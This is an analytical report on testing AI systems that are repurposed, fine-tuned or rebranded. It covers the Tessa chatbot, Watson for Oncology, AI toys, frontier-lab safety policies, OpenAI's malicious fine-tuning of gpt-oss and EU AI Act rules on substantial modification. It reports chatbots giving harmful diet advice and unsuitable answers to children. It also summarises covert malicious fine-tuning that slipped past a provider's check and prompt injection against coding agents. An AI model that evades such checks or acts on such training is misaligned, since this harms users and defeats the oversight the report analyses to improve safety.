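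The scripted version had better evidence behind it than most health chatbots. In a randomised trial published in the *International Journal of Eating Disorders*, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues studied 700 women who were at high risk of an eating disorder but didn't have one. They gave about half of the women access to the chatbot and put the rest on a waiting list. After three and six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen further in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The benefit was small but real, and the chatbot was cheap to provide.

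Cass later upgraded its software. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told the broadcaster NPR that the upgrade included an enhanced question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could now compose replies that no psychologist had written or read. Rauws said that NEDA's contract allowed for the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told NPR that the company had never informed the charity of the change and that the charity would not have approved it. There is no sign that anyone repeated the trial or ran a comparable safety test on the new version.

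In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, and posted the results on Instagram. Tessa had advised her to lose weight, count calories and weigh herself regularly. Such advice is common on diet websites and might be harmless to many people, but it can make an eating disorder worse. A NEDA official at first publicly denied Maxwell's account. After seeing the screenshots, the charity took Tessa offline on 30 May.

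After the upgrade, the trial was still sound evidence about the scripted chatbot, but no longer about the product on NEDA's website. Experts can read every reply in a scripted system before it goes live, while a generative system can produce replies that nobody anticipated. The users had probably changed too. The trial had excluded women who already had an eating disorder, but anyone could open the chatbot on the website, and many visitors presumably had an eating disorder. NEDA was also about to close its human helpline, which drew attention to Tessa and may have led more people in distress to use it, though the charity denied that the chatbot was a replacement.

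The dispute over who knew about the upgrade is the most useful part of the case for a company that buys AI from a supplier. NEDA could not re-test the system after a change it hadn't noticed. A contract requiring the supplier to announce changes and wait for the customer's approval would have given NEDA a chance to re-test.

### IBM Watson for Oncology

IBM built Watson to answer questions on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, where it beat two former champions in 2011. It searched a large collection of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each and gave the best one if its confidence score was high enough. In 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, began adapting the technology to recommend treatments. Doctors entered a patient's details into the resulting product, Watson for Oncology, and received a list of treatments sorted into ones to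 use, consider or avoid.

Winning a television quiz show was evidence that IBM's Watson could find facts in text. Quiz questions have one right answer, but cancer specialists often disagree about the best treatment, which depends on the patient's other illnesses, the drugs available and research that changes from month to month. IBM therefore had to retrain Watson for cancer care, and the quality of that training mattered more than its quiz performance.

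In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous year. According to the slides, IBM's engineers and the hospital's doctors had trained Watson on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. Its advice for each type of cancer reflected the preferences of a few specialists. The slides included examples of unsafe recommendations. For a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, Watson had suggested a combination that included bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning about severe bleeding. The hospital told STAT it believed this recommendation was part of a system test and not advice about a real patient.

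Hospitals that bought or tried Watson did much of the independent testing, usually by comparing its recommendations with their own doctors' decisions. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found agreement in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in India. Lee and colleagues (2018) found that only about half of 656 colon cancer patients in South Korea had received Watson's first-choice treatment. STAT reported that doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in about a third of cases and abandoned it.

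These figures measure how often Watson agreed with doctors, not whether it was safe. Doctors in Seoul and New York may choose different drugs because of insurance rules or national guidelines, without either being wrong. High agreement doesn't prove quality either, since a system that repeats what the doctors would have done anyway adds little. But the spread suggests that a result from one hospital and one type of cancer poorly predicted results for others. Finding out whether Watson helped patients would have required trials that measured patient outcomes.

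Watson for Oncology never became the success IBM had advertised. IBM wound it down and, in January 2022, agreed to sell much of its health data business to an investment firm. Watson's methods are now obsolete, and current language models contain far more medical knowledge, but it is still easy to mistake a famous result in one field for evidence about another. For example, a company might cite a model's medical exam score to support a product that advises patients.

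### Sorting the failures by cause

These failures had several causes, and each calls for a different test. The table separates them as far as the public evidence allows.

| Case | Changed weights | New users | Missing safeguards | Changed product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | None known | Young children | Filters too weak for long chats | Chat model in a toy, with a choice of models |
| Alilo and GoLabs toys | Unknown | Young children | Filters too weak for long chats | Chatbot in a toy |
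| Tessa | Unknown | Probably people who already had an eating disorder | No effective check on generated replies | Generative replies added to a script |
| Watson for Oncology | New training for cancer care | Doctors, later in many countries | Doctors made the final decision | Quiz system turned into a treatment adviser |

Kumma, an AI toy, failed mainly because the model had new users and safeguards were missing. Re-testing the model on a general list of harmful requests would not have helped much, because a toy has to meet a stricter standard than a general chatbot. A tester had to pretend to be a child, keep talking for a long time and judge whether the answers were suitable for a five-year-old.

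Tessa failed mainly because the product changed. The obvious re-test was to have specialists in eating disorders question the new version, including about dieting, before the public could use it. This need not have taken long, given how quickly Maxwell found the problem.

Watson's failure came from the new training itself, so it is the closest of these cases to the fine-tuning experiments. The match is still poor, because those experiments mostly show harmless training weakening a model's refusals, whereas Watson learned its new task from too few realistic examples. None of these cases clearly shows a commercial product becoming dangerous because fine-tuning weakened its refusals. Such failures may be rare, or outsiders may be unable to recognise them because they see only a product's answers and seldom have the original model, its settings and the training data for comparison. Companies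 that find the problem in their own tests have little reason to publicise it.

Most of these failures had more than one cause, so correcting one cause may not be enough. A toy company could fine-tune its model on conversations suitable for children, but the toy's microphone could still pick up children's words incorrectly, or its filters could fail after half an hour.

### The limits of case reports

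A case report shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Suppose 10,000 talking bears each have five conversations a day, and one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong. There would still be a failure every two days on average, enough for alarming screenshots to appear regularly. Screenshots from bears that failed in one conversation in ten would look the same. To tell these failure rates apart, researchers would need the total number of conversations and a fair sample of them, which normally only the company has.

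Even an operator's own impression of its system can mislead. Thompson said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA hadn't previously seen answers like those Maxwell received. This would be reassuring if somebody had been reading all the conversations. If NEDA relied on complaints, it would have missed every user who took the advice or closed the window without reporting it. Complaints would be even less useful for monitoring a toy, because a four-year-old is less likely to report a problem.

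Publicity also affects which cases become known. A teddy bear that talks about sex is more newsworthy than a hiring tool that slightly underrates older applicants, although the hiring tool might harm more people. All the cases here involve health or children, and all except those at some of Watson's hospitals come from the English-language press, so they don't show which industries have the most failures.

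Testers also push harder than most customers. PIRG's researchers were adults who deliberately, and sometimes persistently, brought up sexual topics, and Murray and colleagues say that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. This criticism applies less to the questions about household objects. A small child might well ask "Where can I find knives in the house?", and Kumma answered by listing likely places and advising the user to ask an adult for help. Murray and colleagues also describe the answers they quote as only a sample, because the toys answered the same question differently at different times.

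Common Sense Media's 27% figure has a denominator but reflects the mix of questions its testers chose, not ordinary play. To get a usable rate, a toy company could record its toy's conversations with consenting families, sort them by topic and length, and have people who know about child development judge a random sample from each group.

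## What AI companies re-test and what they leave to customers

OpenAI cut off FoloToy for breaking its usage rules, but the bear's behaviour did not oblige OpenAI to assess GPT-4o again. Leading developers have formal rules on when to assess a model, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares across twelve companies. These rules concern far larger dangers than an unsuitable toy.

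OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is limited to severe risks from a model's most powerful capabilities.

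A health chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could cause thousands of deaths through many small errors. That risk probably wouldn't lead OpenAI to track medical advice, because it tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

### What triggers a new assessment

The table summarises the triggers at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic |
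|---|---|---|
| More capable model | Assesses every frontier model before release | Publishes a separate analysis if a released model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed |
| More training | Assesses the result if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly | Same rule as for a new model |
| Elapsed time | Decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models | Publishes a report on all its released models every three to six months |
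| New release stage | Reviews a model before staff use it and again before release | Publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks |
| New features or forms of access | Assesses again if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | No separate trigger |
| New market alone | No trigger | No trigger |

Under OpenAI's framework, an old report may no longer apply if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model, releases its weights or adds major features. If OpenAI has found that a model falls below the framework's "High" capability level, a fine-tuned or distilled version will "ordinarily" need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to expect it to be significantly more capable. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

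The fine-tuning experiments may make this rule look less reasonable than it is. They mostly showed models refusing less, and OpenAI runs its dangerous-capability tests on a version of the model that hardly refuses. If that version can't give a novice meaningful help, an adapted model that has lost some of its refusals probably can't either. The tests don't measure wrong medical advice, so the rule provides no assurance about it. The rule also doesn't apply to models derived from one that has already reached High.

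OpenAI's strongest models are now beyond that level. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework and concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company's newest rules therefore add checks before release but do little about how customers later use a model.

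OpenAI comes closest to a trigger based on use in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law. For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report if it has reason to believe the old justification no longer holds. Its examples include further training that materially changes what the model can do, a serious incident, and uses or integrations into OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk.

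A new market could count as such a use, but only if it raised one of the large-scale risks the document covers, such as cyberattacks or manipulation of public opinion. One example of harm large enough to qualify is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At the six-month check, OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, and gaining millions of users in schools wouldn't change them.

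Anthropic used to have a more mechanical trigger for re-testing. From October 2024, it planned a full assessment whenever "effective compute", a combined measure of computing power and better methods, had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. Anthropic (2026) says it lengthened this interval from three months to avoid rushed work, and acknowledges finishing one round of evaluations three days late under the three-month rule. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, replaced the schedule with regular Risk Reports, and the current version, 3.4 of July 2026, keeps them.

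One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on where people use a model. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic expects it to apply mainly inside AI companies for now, but says it could later apply to governments and other high-stakes settings. The officer responsible for the policy also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships. So a large sale to an army might lead to a new risk analysis, while a sale to a toy company probably wouldn't.

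The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reflects these priorities. The chapter on misaligned models is organised by how a catastrophe could happen, and one of its claims is that customers' use is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than use inside Anthropic. That may well be right, but a clinic can't use it to estimate how often its assistant will miss a heart attack.

Google DeepMind's triggers are similar. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, version 3 required a risk assessment when the company first released a new frontier model externally, and another if the model gained "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Version 3.1, from April 2026, is the newest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. The outside commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but criticises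 its continued reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

### What companies publish about their own adapted models

Companies that adapt their own models often test more than these frameworks require. OpenAI did so before launching ChatGPT Health. It also publishes system cards (reports on a model's safety tests and safeguards) for some specialised models, sometimes as addenda to an earlier card.

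In September 2025, OpenAI published an addendum for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training for programming. The new material covered the dangers of a coding agent. It described how OpenAI trained the model to refuse to write malware and to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a file or web page. It also described product safeguards, including an isolated workspace and limits on internet access. Readers had to consult the GPT-5 system card for background on the original model.

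OpenAI's card for the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max combined new and old evidence differently. OpenAI assessed the model's hacking ability and judged it very capable but below High. In biology, it treated the model as High, like its other recent models, and applied the safeguards it had built for GPT-5. Carrying over the higher risk level is cautious because a mistake would lead to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones. OpenAI has continued to make specialised models, announcing GPT-6 Cyber on its *Safety* page in November 2026.

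Anthropic published much less about Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that it announced in June 2025. These models refuse less often when working with classified material, and they better understand intelligence documents and certain languages. Anthropic said they had undergone the same safety testing as its other Claude models, but the announcement gave no results. Using the same tests makes the models comparable, but a refusal is often the wrong response for an intelligence analyst. An outsider would need to know which refusals Anthropic had relaxed and whether the others still worked.

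In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic proposed to vet partners whose work required different safeguards, considering how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their use of the model was. This vetting would compensate for weaker filters, but it concerns who uses the model, so it can't show how well the adjusted model works.

Google's model card for MedGemma, released in May 2025, is more useful to a company adapting the model. MedGemma is a version of the open model Gemma 3 for medical text and images. Google reported new medical benchmark scores and compared them with Gemma 3's. It also tested for child safety, harmful content, harmful stereotypes and general medical harms, without safety filters and mostly in English. It reported minimal violations of its policies but gave no rates, so a hospital can't use the safety results to calculate the risk to its own patients.

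The card lists uses that Google had not tested in that first version, including multi-turn conversations and tasks that require comparing several images. Google also warned that MedGemma might be more sensitive to prompt wording than Gemma 3. It told developers to validate the model for their own use, with data that match their patients' age, sex and condition and their imaging equipment. It recommended data that had never been public, because a model's training data may have included public test questions. Google did not intend MedGemma's answers to directly inform diagnosis or treatment without this validation.

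These are close to the "licensing assumptions" that Pearl and Bareinboim want researchers to state. A company building a chatbot for patients could see that Google's results didn't cover long conversations. The reported lack of violations is less dependable. In Nakao and Takemoto's test of simulated hospital robots, the smaller MedGemma was less safe than its general-purpose counterpart, even though Google found few problems in conversation.

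Google DeepMind made a larger change of use when it turned Gemini 2.0 into Gemini Robotics, a family of models for controlling robots. According to its March 2025 technical report, the company relied on Gemini's existing safety training for ordinary conversation. But one of the new models could also point at things in an image, which allowed a kind of harm that this training hadn't addressed. For example, a user could ask it to point to the person in a photo who looks like a criminal.

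The model rejected only 20% of requests to point at someone on the basis of a stereotype before further training, and 96% afterwards. Google DeepMind would have missed the problem if it had checked only the model's written answers.

The researchers also built ASIMOV, a new test with questions about dangerous situations, some based on hospital injury reports. It measures whether a model recognises, for instance, that an action could hurt someone, but not how hard a particular robot arm can hit a person. Google DeepMind relied on the robot's own low-level controllers to deal with collisions and excessive force, so a company that puts the model into a different robot has to test that robot's controllers itself.

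### How OpenAI estimated the worst case for gpt-oss

A developer that releases a model's weights can't withdraw them or control what other people do with them. So before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make them. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company reasoned that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could modify the model.

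Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained separate versions of the model to be as capable as possible in two fields:

- For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The model could browse the web during this training.
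- For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI then tested the modified versions of gpt-oss and other models for dangerous capabilities. The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High in both fields. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had not reached High in either field, even with OpenAI's advanced training methods. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

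The second comparison was with other open models, because a release adds little danger if an equally capable model is already available. OpenAI found that on most biology tests, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but didn't substantially advance them. This finding is about added risk, so it doesn't show that the existing level of risk was acceptable.

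This test's main advantage for repurposing is that it covers many adapted models at once. A hospital that fine-tunes gpt-oss on patient letters has less expertise than OpenAI and isn't trying to make the model dangerous. If OpenAI's deliberate attempt stayed below High, the hospital's version almost certainly will too. The hospital therefore has little reason to pay for its own biological-weapons evaluation, and it probably couldn't carry one out.

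The result still depends on how well OpenAI drew out the model's abilities, and OpenAI treats any single attempt as a lower bound because better tools and methods keep appearing. An attacker in late 2026 could use training data or software that didn't exist in August 2025, so the conclusion about gpt-oss may become less certain each year. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in releasing the model and made the final judgment itself, although outside experts reviewed the method.

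The test also covered only two fields. It did not measure whether a fine-tuned gpt-oss would encourage an eating disorder, reject job applicants unfairly or miss an asthma emergency. In those cases, the danger comes from ordinary mistakes or weakened refusals, and the worst case depends on who the users are. A toy company could run a similar test by having adults who understand children spend several hours trying to get its toy to discuss unsuitable topics, but no AI developer could do this in advance for every product.

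### The conditions for customers

Developers use contracts to cover much of what they haven't tested. Their usage policies in late 2025 differed on health advice. Anthropic allowed it in consumer products if a qualified professional reviewed the content before consumers saw it and the company offering the product disclosed its use of AI. The same conditions applied to advice in other fields, including law, finance and insurance, but not to wellness advice such as tips on sleep and exercise. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" but did not define "appropriate". Google's terms for renting access to Gemini prohibited using it in clinical practice or to provide medical advice.

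The clinic's assistant from the first example would have had trouble with all three. It replies to patients within seconds, so a nurse can't check each answer first. If the medical company required human review, it would have a different product, in which the model drafts a reply and a nurse approves it. The company would then have to test the nurse and the model together, since a tired nurse may approve a wrong draft.

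The rules about children also varied. Google's terms excluded products aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them. Anthropic let organisations serve minors if they added safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. OpenAI prohibited exposing minors to age-inappropriate content. These rules covered what a toy company must prevent, but they set no maximum failure rate or minimum number of test conversations.

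Policies also depend on enforcement. OpenAI acted against FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings, when the bear was already on sale. A developer that hosts a model can check its traffic for misuse, but a child's question about matches looks much like anyone else's unless the developer knows the customer sells toys.

AI companies may attach hardly any conditions to downloadable weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, and asks users in a short policy to obey the law. The same medical company would therefore face a professional-review rule if it rented OpenAI's models but not if it downloaded gpt-oss, even though the downloaded model would come with fewer of OpenAI's safeguards.

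When customers fine-tune a hosted model, the developer can test the result. In 2025, OpenAI's documentation described an automatic check of each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, sexual content involving minors and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category had its own limit on failed examples, and OpenAI blocked any model that exceeded one. The log that Fraser and colleagues saw after fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini probably came from this check.

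Such a check is valuable because it happens after every training run, even if the customer didn't think to test. But passing it doesn't show that a model is safe in the customer's domain. The categories follow OpenAI's policies, so a model that confidently recommends the wrong dose to a patient may pass.

Determined customers can also evade checks. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on examples that each looked harmless, and the model then acted on harmful requests 99% of the time when users wrote them in a code it had learned. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o models that were also fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and a test of refusals can easily miss this problem.

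### Whether adapting companies publish tests

Public documentation contains little evidence that customers do any domain testing that developers leave to them. Chae and colleagues found gaps in the documentation of even Hugging Face's most popular models, which include many original models from large companies, and broader surveys found more gaps.

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, but those models accounted for most downloads. Around three-quarters of the cards had information about training, but only about one in six had a section on evaluation, and a similar share discussed limitations. An evaluation section can consist entirely of accuracy scores, so the share with safety results was presumably lower.

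*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family relationships among 1.86 million models on the same site to examine how documentation changes when people adapt models. Model cards tended to get shorter from one generation to the next and to contain more template and automatically generated text. Licences tended to become more permissive, often in violation of the original model's terms. A developer's restriction on medical use can therefore disappear after two or three adaptations, and the person who downloads the last model may never learn that it existed.

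Most models on Hugging Face are experiments that nobody sells, so these surveys are weak evidence about commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer and colleagues, is more relevant because it covers 30 prominent AI agents, including products that run on another company's model. For 25 of them, the researchers found no published results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. The sample includes well-funded companies that could easily afford to publish a test report.

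A company that publishes no test results may still have tested its product thoroughly and shared the results only with customers or a regulator. It may fear that publishing failures will help competitors or plaintiffs. But unpublished results are of little use to someone choosing a product. A hospital can ask to see them before it signs a contract, while a parent buying a toy can't.

### Who is in the best position to test

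Developers have good reasons to leave some of the testing to their customers. OpenAI can't know which documents a clinic will add, how its nurses work or what its patients are likely to misunderstand. With thousands of customers, it couldn't run a study like Mount Sinai's for each one. The adapting company also earns money from the new use and can decide not to sell the product, so it seems fair for it to pay for the testing.

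A company that repurposes a model often lacks the knowledge to test it well. It doesn't know what the model learned in training, how its refusals work or which weaknesses the developer has already found. If it rents access to the model, it may not be able to tell a fault in its own prompt from a change in the developer's filters. A start-up with five employees may have neither a doctor to write test cases nor a statistician to decide how many it needs. If developers leave every test to such companies, hundreds of them have to discover the same weakness separately.

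Some uses are common enough for the developer to write one test for everybody, as OpenAI did for health with HealthBench. A small medical company can run the same questions on its adapted model and see whether the scores have fallen. The company then has a smaller set of checks left to do, which depend on local knowledge, such as whether the assistant gives the right emergency number and clinic hours.

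This arrangement works only if the developer and the adapting company share information with each other. The developer would have to publish failure rates by type of request, provide its test questions and scoring software where that is safe, and warn customers before changing a model or filter. The adapting company would have to tell the developer who its users are and report serious failures. Before the bear went on sale, OpenAI could then have asked FoloToy for results from long test conversations that used child testers' prompts, and compared them with what it already knew about its safeguards weakening in long exchanges.

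## EU rules on substantial modification and changes of purpose

Developers and the companies that adapt their models can mostly decide how much to tell each other. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will make some of this sharing compulsory and require a new assessment of some repurposed products. These rules apply from December 2027 and cover only what the Act calls high-risk systems.

An AI system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, for which EU product law requires an outside check. The clinic's assistant could qualify on either ground, because Annex III also lists systems for triaging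 patients in emergency care.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, which uses the system in its work, has fewer. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. Among Annex III uses, outside bodies currently have a role in this assessment only for biometric systems, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July. A company that sells a hiring tool therefore assesses its own product.

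### What counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk system needs another assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that has at least one of two effects:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
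- it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, examines the AI Act's definition of substantial modification in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written for the Brussels think tank CERRE. A company might affect a system's compliance with the Act by retraining it on data that change its accuracy for some groups of people, or by adding tools that let it act more independently.

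An AI system's intended purpose depends on what the provider has written about it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the Act's definition, which covers instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A new brochure can therefore change a system's intended purpose even if the software stays the same.

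### Three ways to become the provider

The company that changes a system often isn't its original provider. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system, and take on a provider's duties, in three ways. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the current text. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Article 25(1) | What the company does | Example | Effect on earlier test results |
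|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system | A staffing agency sells a vendor's CV-ranking tool under its own brand | They still hold if the applicants and jobs are similar |
| (b) | Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | A retailer adds video analysis to the tool | They hold only for what the change doesn't affect |
| (c) | Gives a system not classified as high-risk a purpose that makes it high-risk | A company turns a general chat system into a recruiting tool | No conformity assessment exists to build on |

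For rebranding, a contract can assign the duties differently. In all three cases, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system. If the original provider makes the modification, it remains the provider and has to carry out the new assessment.

Article 25(1) applies to finished systems. A company that downloads a model's weights and builds a hiring tool around them has made its own system, so it is the provider from the start. Separate rules determine whether it also becomes the provider of a new model.

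### Which tests a new assessment has to repeat

Under Article 43(4) and Recital 128, a substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. Read strictly, this could mean repeating every test, but the AI Act borrowed the idea of substantial modification from older product law, which is less demanding. The older rule appears in the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). As Schnurr summarises it, companies have to update the technical documentation only for aspects of the product that the modification affects, and they don't have to repeat tests for the rest.

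An old test result still counts if the change didn't affect what the test measured. This is the closest EU law comes to a general answer on whether earlier results carry over.

The Blue Guide's criteria for treating a modified product as new are that:

- its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee;
- the hazard is of a different kind, or the risk has increased;
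- someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

According to the law firm CMS, whoever made the change then has the same duties as an original manufacturer, including technical documentation and CE marking. The law firm Cooley (2022) notes that the 2022 edition added a section on software with a similar three-part test. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

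The AI Act's definition of substantial modification is broader in one respect, because it covers an unplanned change of the assessed purpose even if the hazard is the same and the risk hasn't risen. If a company moved a hiring tool to a less risky use on the Annex III list, the tool would still need a new assessment.

The Blue Guide's principle that unaffected aspects need no retesting works well for products with separable parts. A lift maker that fits new doors can test the doors and keep its results for the cables. The fine-tuning experiments showed that a fine-tuned model can't be divided this way, so a company can't call an aspect unaffected just because the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with it. The company would have to run at least a short version of the old test to find out, which reduces the saving from reusing earlier results.

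Changes outside the model are often easier to isolate. Schnurr proposes that official guidance should sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system (such as tools, data sources and system prompts), the safeguards, or organisational arrangements such as human oversight. If an employer stops having a recruiter review each rejection, for example, the model's accuracy scores are still valid, but any test of the recruiter and the tool together no longer applies.

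The Blue Guide isn't binding, and its principle isn't in the text of the AI Act, so a court could demand more. The EU is also revising the product framework behind it.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid some repeat assessments by describing future changes in the first one. Article 43(4) explicitly allows this for systems that keep learning after they go on the market, provided that the provider determines the changes to the system and its performance beforehand and records them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the system must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks. US medical-device rules include a similar scheme.

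The Act doesn't prescribe a detailed format for such a plan, but a useful one would specify the data, the tests and the acceptable results. The maker of a hiring tool might plan to retrain it every year on the same kind of job applications, rerun a fixed set of accuracy and bias tests, and release the new version only if the scores stay within a stated range. Under this plan, the company wouldn't need a new conformity assessment, but it would still have to test every version.

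Providers can choose how much the first assessment covers. A broad assessment costs more but allows for changes that customers are likely to make, so customers who make them do not have to pay for their own assessments. For a vendor with hundreds of similar customers, the broad assessment would probably be cheaper overall.

Small updates can also add up. If each monthly retraining lowered the tool's accuracy for older applicants by half a percentage point, accuracy for that group would fall by six points in a year, although no single update looked important. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office could require a periodic check for such drift, but notes that this would add to companies' costs.

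A planned change to one system can even invalidate tests of another, as in his example of a hospital that uses connected AI systems from different vendors. The first system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses this estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it on the ward to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first system's vendor then releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients.

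That update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other vendors validated their systems with the old estimates. A patient who now counts as low-risk gets a less sensitive alarm, and nobody has tested whether that alarm is sensitive enough. It is unclear under the Act who has to assess the combination. Only the hospital sees all the systems working together, so it would be sensible for it to test them together after each update.

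### A hiring tool with new uses

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed it only for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined profile of skills. The retailer's HR department later starts using the tool to evaluate employees for promotion. At the same time, it supplies the tool with performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends whether they fit the job.

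These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't anticipate them. Promotion is a distinct use on the high-risk list, and the vendor never trained or validated the model on the new data. The retailer would become the provider. It might keep the vendor's results for ranking applicants to shop jobs if that part of the tool works as before, but it would need new results for employees and for video. Attendance records, for instance, could disadvantage people with chronic illnesses, and video analysis might work less well for people with some accents or disabilities.

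The video feature could also be illegal regardless of its test results. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, so a tool that inferred a candidate's enthusiasm from facial expressions might fall under the ban.

To check promotions for bias, the retailer may need data on employees' ethnicity or health. The European Parliament and Council clarified that a provider of a high-risk system may use such sensitive data to find and correct bias only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. The provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

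The legal position is less certain when the retailer or the vendor makes only one change. The middle column of the next table follows Schnurr's analysis. The last column lists the earlier results that each change would make doubtful, a subject he doesn't discuss in detail.

| Change | New assessment needed? | Earlier results in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions, new company data and video analysis | Very likely | Everything about employees and video |
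| Outside candidates for all of the retailer's jobs | Unclear | Accuracy and bias for jobs other than entry-level ones |
| Regular retraining on the last 12 months of applications | Unclear, but not if planned and within limits | Accuracy and bias for each group |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear | Shares of each group that reach the shortlist |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated | Nearly all results that depend on the model |

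Schnurr considers the extension to all jobs ambiguous because the purpose broadens within a single listed use, recruitment. But the case for a new assessment looks fairly strong, since the vendor assessed the tool specifically for entry-level shop jobs, and tests on cashier applications are weak evidence of how it ranks accountants.

The changed cut-off is harder to classify. The retailer changes it on a settings page that the vendor provided, so the vendor evidently expected some adjustment. But the change can considerably alter the tool's effect on applicants even if the code and training data stay the same. Suppose younger applicants score 60 on average and older ones 55, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.

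| Cut-off | Younger applicants shortlisted | Older applicants shortlisted | Older applicants' rate divided by younger applicants' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 |

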